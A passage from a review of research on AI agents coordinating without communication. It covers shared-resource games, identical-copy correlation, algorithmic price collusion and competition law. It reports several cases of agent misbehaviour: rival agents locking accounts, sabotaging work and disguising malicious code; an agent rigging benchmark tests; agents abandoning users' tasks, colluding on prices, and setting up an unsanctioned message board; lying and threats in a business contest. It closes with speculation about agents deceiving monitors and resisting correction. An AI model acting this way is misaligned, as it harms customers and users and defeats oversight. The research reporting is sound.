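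At the end, the researchers removed all the agents, exposed the abandoned machines to a series of disasters, and scored how well the machines kept working. Machines from the shared world without explicit culture, where agents could neither talk nor copy programs, averaged 0.0446, about 25 percent more than the 0.0356 for the best of the isolated agents.

This comparison doesn't show how much messages or copying would have added. Many agents built the machines in a shared world, while each isolated world had a single builder, so some of the gain may come from the number of builders rather than from their reading one another's traces. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *SwarmWorld*, quotes its conclusion that interaction is most valuable when results depend on building and maintaining a whole range of technology. Separate attempts provide many chances to find one outstanding device, but no way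 to combine designs. Envisioning, a technology reference site, reports that isolated search remained competitive for finding such a device, and that the practical benefit of explicit culture depended on the outcome and the timescale.

At the University of Bristol, Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave language models a store of text that decays like a trail. Three agents took part in each run of 100 cycles. They remembered nothing from one cycle to the next, and their instructions were little more than to explore, play and continue their work. They could write to the store and send one another messages, but both decayed. The probability that a letter in a record t cycles old became corrupted followed the curve

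p = 1/(1 + e^(−(t − 10)/2))

which is 3 percent after three cycles, 50 percent after ten and 95 percent after 16, when the system deleted the record. To preserve anything longer, an agent had to read it in time and write it out again.

Some groups kept adding to a few large records, so 38 to 52 percent of what they read from storage was corrupted. Others wrote fresh summaries each cycle and read them in the next, which kept corruption between 5 and 18 percent. Still others put much of their content into the records' names, which stayed intact until the system deleted the records. Some invented names remained in use for almost the whole run, long after the records that first contained them had disappeared.

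Every group also came to label records by cycle number. The prompt included the current cycle number for all the agents, so they could easily find records with that number in the name. The number worked as a focal point, like "heads" in Schelling's experiment.

The study is weaker evidence about silent agents, because they could send messages. Judging by the shares that Jones and Hauert publish, messages made up between about a fifth and almost two-thirds of the text that agents took in. The agents also had no task, so the results show that a group can maintain shared material, but not whether this would help it do a job. Jones and Hauert point out that they did only ten long runs, none of them without decay, so they can't say that decay caused the behaviour. *TerraLingua* (2026) has a similar limitation, because its language-model agents could also talk. They had short lives but left behind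 texts that outlived them, and they developed cooperative norms and a division of labour.

Zou, Zhu and colleagues tested decaying records in *Waggle* (2026), where all the agents use the same trained policy, see only their own neighbourhood and pass on short records that expire. Each time an agent relays a record, the record's remaining lifetime falls by at least one step, and the agent can't make the evidence in it look stronger. When 64 agents had to combine private pieces of text, they succeeded 58.2 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for teams that used fixed rules or exchanges that left no lasting record. The training may account for part of this gap. Because the agents are identical, they have trouble taking different roles, just as the five robots at the five doors did.

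Durable traces can also preserve mistakes. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) cites earlier work in which teams of language models without central verification spread errors. It proposes that programming agents coordinate through a shared list of issues and proposed code changes, with review agents checking each change before it becomes part of the product. The paper does not test whether a single prompt can set up such a factory. Review can remove errors much as evaporation removes old trails, but it requires agents to judge which traces are wrong and gives them control over other agents' work.

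### Whether a trace is a message

Salman and colleagues define stigmergy as "a form of indirect communication and coordination", while others describe the TERMES robots as working without explicit communication. Both usages are reasonable, because "trace" covers different things. One way to separate them is by whether an agent would still leave the trace if nobody else could read it. A robot would still mow the lawn, and an agent in *SwarmWorld* would still want its machine to run, so their traces are by-products of useful work. A robot that shines ultraviolet light on the floor gains nothing from the mark unless it needs the trail to find its own way back. If it marks the floor for others, it is using the floor to send messages. The Bristol store is hard to distinguish from a noticeboard, since agents use it to leave text for one another.

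Banning radio doesn't limit what agents can tell one another if they can write on their surroundings and share a code. A hundred floor tiles that robots can mark or leave blank hold 100 bits, enough for about 12 letters of ordinary computer text. Llanes and colleagues write that communication can also take the form of one agent observing the others' states. By that definition, almost every team of robots with cameras would be communicating.

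For an engineer, the practical differences matter more than the label. A trace needs no radio link, and it can reach a robot that arrives hours later. But that robot has to come to the right place, and anyone who passes can read the trace or spoil it. The robot that left the trace also doesn't know whether anyone has seen it, which is the same problem the two generals have with unreliable messengers. Traces therefore suit mowing, foraging and building, where each robot can add its part whenever it arrives. A drone can't land using marks the rover left a minute ago, because the drone has to see where the rover is now.

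## Language-model agents that share a resource without talking

Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of advice about taking turns, contributing one's share and not overfishing, so agents built on them start with many human conventions. These conventions might help agents cooperate without communicating, much as the habit of saying "heads" first helped Schelling's participants. In experiments, agents have often contributed a fair share to a common fund, but they have done worse when they had to limit what they took or act differently from one another.

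### A lake shared by five copies

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early simulation in which five copies of one language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses a catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit. Agents that catch 10 tons each can continue indefinitely and catch 120 tons each in a year. If they try to catch 12 tons each, the stock falls to 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and they empty the lake in the third, having caught 32 tons each. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

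In the standard version, the agents see one another's catches each month and then discuss them. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, running each version five times. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 percent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 percent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 percent, while most of the others never did. Removing the discussion for the four best models raised overuse by 22 percent, although the agents could still see every catch.

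In most discussions, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable amount, which gave them a common number to keep to. But lack of communication was only part of the problem, because when Piatti and colleagues asked individual models how much to take, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time.

Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones can also drain a shared resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent had to keep its own electricity supply going, and could switch off some demand, store energy or contribute to the reserve. It could see how full the reserve was, but it couldn't see what the others put in or took out, or send them messages. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce everyone's future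 supply.

A reserve that holds S and has a capacity of K grows each round by

r·S·(1 − S/K)

This growth peaks at rK/4, when the reserve is half full. Together, the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from the reserve per round. The researchers varied only r and measured how far, on average, the reserve fell below half full.

| Largest possible growth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
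|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

At the lowest growth rate, the agents practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. They could have avoided this by using a little less. The researchers calculated that even selfish agents would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95 percent of the one before, but would drain it at 90 percent. The models' results resembled those of the less patient agents, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues can't tell whether the models were impatient or planned poorly. They also didn't let the agents talk in any version, so the study doesn't show how much that would have helped.

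### Copies that choose alike

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, describes several experiments with groups of Claude models. In one, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents wrote short stories on any subject they liked, and several titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

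Copies of one model differ only in what they have read so far and in the software around them. If these are the same too, the copies tend to make the same choice, even from a huge range of options. Two agents picked at random from the 30 would have chosen the same branch name at least 35 percent of the time. This tendency helps when agents need to match but causes trouble when they need to spread out.

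Anthropic also had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. The agents' similarity alone doesn't explain this, because identical agents could all have made requests less often. Each agent also stood to gain by making requests more often than the others, as a Wi-Fi device would by shortening its random wait. Anthropic gives figures for only this run and doesn't say how many agents took part. It suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but doesn't report whether one would have prevented the excess requests.

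A small correlation between agents' choices is enough to overload a shared resource. Suppose 100 agents share a service that can handle 50 of them, and each uses it with probability one half. If N agents each use the service with probability p, and every pair of choices has correlation c, the variance of the number of users is

N·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)·c]

With independent choices, the number of users has a standard deviation of 5. A correlation of only 0.1 between choices raises this to about 16.5, so large overloads become common. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) applies this reasoning to the El Farol bar problem. Agents can safely share one random rule as long as each draws its own random numbers. The danger is that agents reason in similar ways about the same past attendance, so they all go or all stay at home.

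In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total reward, even though they could talk to one another. Choosing alike should help in this game, because two copies that always make the same choice can only both cooperate or both defect, and they get a higher reward if they cooperate.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models in single-round games without messages. They told each model that it was playing a copy of itself. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the payoff in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. Most models scored above 0 in games that reward matching choices. In a game that rewards different choices, three of Google's smaller Gemma models scored below −0.5.

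The two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium in nearly all the games, including that one. Identical agents in identical positions couldn't reliably do this, so the two copies must have differed in some way. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player number to break the tie, but the researchers queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and a capable model might have used those labels. They didn't test Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.6 Luna in larger teams because of the cost. Most of the smaller models fell below the equilibrium in teams with three possible actions.

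### Giving each copy its own part

Even a visible label may not be enough for agents to coordinate. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect eight balls in at most ten steps without talking. In one version, an agent could take a ball only if the other chose a different one. With the randomness of the model's output set to zero, the pair never finished, even when one agent was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Each time they chose the same ball, both changed their choices in the same way and collided again.

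More randomness helps the agents make different choices, but only up to a point. Like the five robots at five doors, agents that follow the same rule separate best by choosing evenly at random. Two agents choosing among eight balls this way would pick different balls seven times in eight. If a task needed both agents on the same ball, however, they would pick the same one only one time in eight.

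Asking each agent to predict what the other will do doesn't solve the problem either. The predictions were right more than 90 percent of the time when the agents had to match, which they could do without predicting, but only about 30 percent of the time when they had to divide the balls.

Yuan and colleagues instead wrote a prompt that asks each agent to work out whether a target needs one agent or several, derive a division of labour for the whole team, and take the part that matches its own label. An agent labelled Leader might start at the top of the list and one labelled Follower at the bottom. This raised success across their collecting tasks to 99.6 percent, from 71.1 percent with prompts that asked agents to predict one another. In GovSim, the total gain rose from 207 to 400. The method needs no messages or training, but somebody has to give each agent a different label and show them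 all the same scene. Agents that reason differently may also derive different divisions, at least at first.

### Does more reasoning help?

A model that reasons at length before it acts might foresee the collapse of a shared resource, but it might also notice that it can gain by letting others contribute. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied this in a public goods game with seven copies of a model and no messages. In each of 15 rounds, the agents first chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another and a group without this option. Each agent then chose how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's fund, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. If all seven agents were in one group, each token contributed returned only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it.

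| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason before answering, contributed less than the others. o1-mini's explanations included the point that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is correct for a single round. But the pattern is less clear within o3-mini, whose average contribution rose with more reasoning. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the result may reflect OpenAI's training as much as reasoning in general.

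The energy experiment gives a more recent comparison of the same models with more and less reasoning. At the lowest growth rate, more reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46 to 10 percent, but it made no clear difference for GPT-5.4-mini or Grok-4.3.

### A fair share at any risk

Contributing to a fund doesn't show that an agent has understood why it should. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models from five companies. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a fund in each of ten rounds. They see one another's past payments but can't talk. If the fund reaches 120, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys all their savings with probability p. Splitting the 120 equally leaves each player with 20. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep 40·(1 − p), so reaching the target is worthwhile for the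 group only if p is above one half.

In groups of six copies, four of the five models paid about 20 each at every risk above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually paid far more than the target required. In an earlier experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent and none did when it was 10 percent. When the researchers asked them separately, three of the models could mostly identify which strategy earned more at a given risk, but they still paid the same amount. Two of those three also paid about 20 when there was no risk, which a strong dislike of risk would not explain.

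Always paying an equal share works well as long as every agent does it. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents paid exactly the target of 120 every time, which left no margin if one agent paid less. When a Qwen3-235B agent, which usually paid nothing in the last round, replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 groups reached the target.

### What prompts change, and what training changes

Huynh and colleagues also changed the prompt. In the standard version, the fund was a "climate account" and the group "must" reach the target. A second version used neutral words. A third was also neutral but added that only the player's own final cash mattered. The table shows the average payment per player when there was no risk, so every unit paid was wasted.

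| Model | Standard prompt | Neutral words | Neutral words and selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Removing the moral language made little difference. Stating a selfish goal stopped most of the waste, but most models still didn't adjust their payments to the risk. At a risk of 10 percent, Claude Haiku and Gemini paid about 20 even under the selfish prompt. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

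A prompt can also encourage restraint. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to GovSim telling agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" With the added sentence, the resource lasted four months longer on average. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which the programmers had calculated, so it may have helped by sparing them the arithmetic and giving them all the same number.

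Telling agents to cooperate isn't always enough, even when they can talk. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found that several capable models withheld information from others even though sharing it had no downside for them and the prompt told them to help. Small incentives for sharing improved cooperation in these models. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that had failed because they lacked the skill.

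The studies of GovSim, the energy reserve and the two funds used models as their developers had released them, so they can't show what a different training reward would have done. Huynh and colleagues hypothesize that training after the initial stage may teach models to contribute their share. The training experiments described earlier provide more direct evidence. Advantage Alignment made language models better partners, while the shaper learned to exploit its partner.

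### Agents with contradictory tasks

A prompt can also create a conflict between agents that would otherwise have none. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. The program ran on a machine that all three could change, and none of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials with each model.

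The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these an agent first won by force and then restored the others' access.

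The agents had no message channel, but they could leave notes in files and in the descriptions of their code changes. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, they used these notes to apologise and explain their instructions, then removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

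## When silent cooperation harms others

Social welfare, as defined in the first section, counts only the agents' own rewards, so it can rise while people outside the group lose. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects cooperate by keeping silent, although the police would much rather they confessed. Similarly, when two sellers compete on price, each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does, and their customers then pay more. Keeping prices high without an agreement is the tacit collusion mentioned in the first section.

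Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs learn to do this by themselves. In their basic market, two sellers each pay 1 to make a unit of their product. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from the first is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 in the square brackets represents the option of buying nothing. The first seller's profit is (p₁ − 1)·q₁. In this standard model of demand, the customers' surplus (what the products are worth to them beyond the price) is 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the expression in square brackets. The table compares the Nash equilibrium of a single round with the price a monopolist owning both products would charge.

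| | Competitive (Nash) | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.93 |
| Profit of each seller | 0.223 | 0.337 |
| Customers' surplus | 0.715 | 0.327 |
| Customers who buy nothing | 6% | 27% |

If both sellers move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, they gain 0.23 between them and their customers lose 0.39.

### What the pricing programs learned

Each seller in the experiment was an independent Q-learning program that chose among 15 prices. It received both sellers' latest prices and its own profit, and weighted each round's profit at 95 percent of the previous round's. It had no information about demand, couldn't send messages, and tried random prices less often as the session went on. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

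Calvano and colleagues measured the result with the profit gain

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit per seller, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. With two sellers, it averaged 85 percent in their main setting, or a profit of about 0.32 each. It stayed between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of learning settings. It was 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four. In early laboratory experiments with people, groups of four or more almost never colluded tacitly, though some later experiments found more collusion.

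Calvano and colleagues didn't take high prices alone as proof that the programs were colluding. An earlier study had found that programs raised prices even when they had no memory and ignored the future, so they couldn't have been deterring one another. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, the profit gain was small when the programs had no memory and fell to 16 percent when they valued each round at only 35 percent of the one before.

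The researchers also forced one program to cut its price for a single round after learning had ended. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next round. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the cut lowered the long-run profit of the program that made it, typically by 3 to 4 percent. The programs seemed to have learned a forgiving form of the retaliation that can sustain cooperation in repeated games.

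### Retaliation or incomplete learning

Prices may also stay high because the programs stopped experimenting before they learned how to profit from undercutting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls this spurious collusion, and considers collusion genuine when rewards and punishments sustain the high prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and then switched learning off. They reproduced the retaliation. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, bringing an average immediate gain of 0.035 and later losses of 0.208. But other tests cast doubt on whether retaliation was what kept prices high:

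- When they forced a program to raise its price, its rival also responded with a price cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- They paired each program with a scripted seller that kept its price high until the program undercut it, then competed forever. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the programs had undercut it.
- They calculated the most profitable plan against each program's frozen partner. It earned 17.5 percent more, on average, than the strategy the program had learned.

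The last result most weakens the idea that retaliation deters price cuts. The programs' retaliation made it unprofitable to cut prices once and then return to the old strategy, but a seller that planned further ahead could still have gained by undercutting.

Calvano and colleagues reported that their programs gave up only about 0.2 percent of profit on average by not responding optimally. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check covered only one change at a time, which would explain most of the difference between that result and their own. Longer training also matters. In five pairs of programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained until their strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the best plan gained 10.4 percent.

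However, after a small forced price cut, both of Calvano and colleagues' programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which looks more like punishment than a simple drift back to the old price. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a faster algorithm that could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36 percent of simulations, punishment made one-round deviations unprofitable. When punishment didn't support the high prices, the profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

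The dispute may not matter to customers. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the argument that high prices are harmful whatever learning process produced them. But the cause affects which remedies might work. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen programs from different training runs, prices fell from 67 to 13 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels, because each program had learned to coordinate only with its own partner. Separating partners would therefore lower prices, though perhaps not for long. When Calvano and colleagues let their re-paired programs keep learning, the profit gain fell to about 20 percent but then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

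It is also unclear how well these experiments apply to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests weaker competition, because a lone adopter would probably have gained too if the software had merely helped each station set better prices. But the pattern can't show whether the programs were punishing price cuts. Assad and colleagues also had to infer which stations used such software from sudden changes in their pricing.

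### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs learn slowly. With typical settings, the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour. Language models don't need this training.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning colluding or avoiding price wars. The agents kept prices above the competitive level under both prompts tested. A prompt with a warning against undermining profitability led to profits close to the monopoly level. Prices were lower under the other prompt, which included the statement that lower prices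 usually sell more.

Some agents wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether these notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran the next round. The agents then set higher prices. The main results also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

These results don't hold equally for every model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that average prices under the second prompt were below the competitive level. Lee tested inexpensive models from four companies in a market with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79 percent of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini agents 72 percent and DeepSeek agents 24 percent. GPT agents captured none, because they raised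 their prices above the monopoly level and lost too many customers.

Using different models didn't reliably restore competition. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than expected from each model's results alone, because Gemini started with high prices and kept them high. The other sellers priced slightly below it, and Claude and DeepSeek earned more than Gemini. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by contrast, found that pairing language models with Q-learning programs prevented lasting coordination. In that study, prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two language-model sellers but only 3 percent above it with five.

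How a company sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high if they saw rivals' full price history and chose a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only periodically chose a range of prices to draw from, moved towards competitive prices when they faced one another.

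Anthropic tested groups of three to eight agents that each bought goods at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion, but it doesn't report profits or the number of runs for this experiment. Matching prices alone wouldn't prove collusion, because sellers of identical goods can also reach the same price by competing.

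The board let the agents quickly see any price cut, which a reward-punishment strategy requires. It also let customers compare prices, so hiding the listings to prevent collusion could make bargains harder to find.

### A law that looks for an agreement

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors. American law forbids contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and European law also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. Investigators therefore look for messages, meetings or other signs that sellers coordinated. Calvano and colleagues' programs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action", and each seller could truthfully say it had told its program only to make money.

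Banning high prices would create other problems. Every shop is allowed to look at its competitors' prices, and a court can't easily order one to ignore them or decide how far it should undercut them. Calvano and colleagues explain that authorities have tolerated tacit collusion partly because remedies are hard to design and partly because they thought people could rarely achieve it. The experiments weaken the second reason, but remedies are still hard to design.

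It is also unclear whom to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, the model that pushed prices up earned less than some of the models that followed it, so penalising the leader would miss the sellers that gained most. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

The Canadian and British competition authorities published papers on this problem in 2018, and the US Federal Trade Commission discussed it at hearings that year. In the best-known American case, the Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents. The two sides proposed a settlement in 2025. That case differs because a shared supplier gives investigators a link between competitors, which is missing when separate programs only monitor public prices.

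In 2026 Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said that a company can't claim to have a serious compliance programme if nobody understands its pricing technology. He added that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His statements put pressure on companies to examine their software, but don't settle whether high prices are illegal when companies haven't agreed to set them.

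Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a seller's program and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager. Bichler and colleagues' results imply that such a test would have to include the whole set-up, because the model and prompt alone don't determine how an agent sets prices.

Garra compared three remedies in simulation. Adding a warning to the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Charging agents for the damages they could expect to pay if caught brought prices close to that level, and adding another active seller lowered them further. Expected damages work like the road toll described earlier, except that an enforcer has to detect the overcharge. If the enforcer catches one case in five, damages must be at least five times the illegal gain to make collusion unprofitable on average.

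### Training against three failures at once

A designer who wants agents to compete may try to keep them from communicating. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation set up a shared message board, so designers need to check that agents have no way to communicate. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which Anderson wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns against concluding from such cases that collusion is the only danger. Training that reduces one of the three failures, miscoordination, conflict or collusion, can make another more likely.

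In the pricing game, two sellers who each have a prosocial weight of 0.5 both want to maximise their joint profit, which the monopoly price does. Yet the same weight makes both agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. A designer can't tell from a table of the agents' payoffs in which game cooperation does harm, because the table leaves out the customers.

Anderson describes similar tensions in several kinds of training. Laboratories train agents to work as assistants under a coordinating agent. This should reduce miscoordination, but it may also teach them to defer to other agents, which OpenAI believes played an important part in the July incident. Such training can also reward brief messages that people find hard to interpret, which would make collusion harder to detect.

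Rewarding each agent for its apparent contribution could discourage this deference, but it gives agents a reason to exaggerate their work, or to hide it so that others can't take credit for it.

Competitive training may make agents harder to exploit, but it risks more conflict. Anderson cites a simulated business contest in which Claude lied, threatened rivals, refused refunds and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out for Opus 4.8. The training apparently produced collusion as well as conflict, which complicates the idea of a simple trade-off. Anderson also suspects that agents trained to resist manipulation may hold their current goals more firmly and become harder for people to correct.

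Much of this is still conjecture. Public information shows only that laboratories train agents as assistants to other agents, and Anderson says it isn't yet clear how strongly behaviour spread between agents in the July incident. Penalising bad behaviour directly may not solve the problem. If lying or colluding still brings a high reward, adding a language model as a monitor gives agents a reason to hide it better or to work together to deceive the monitor.
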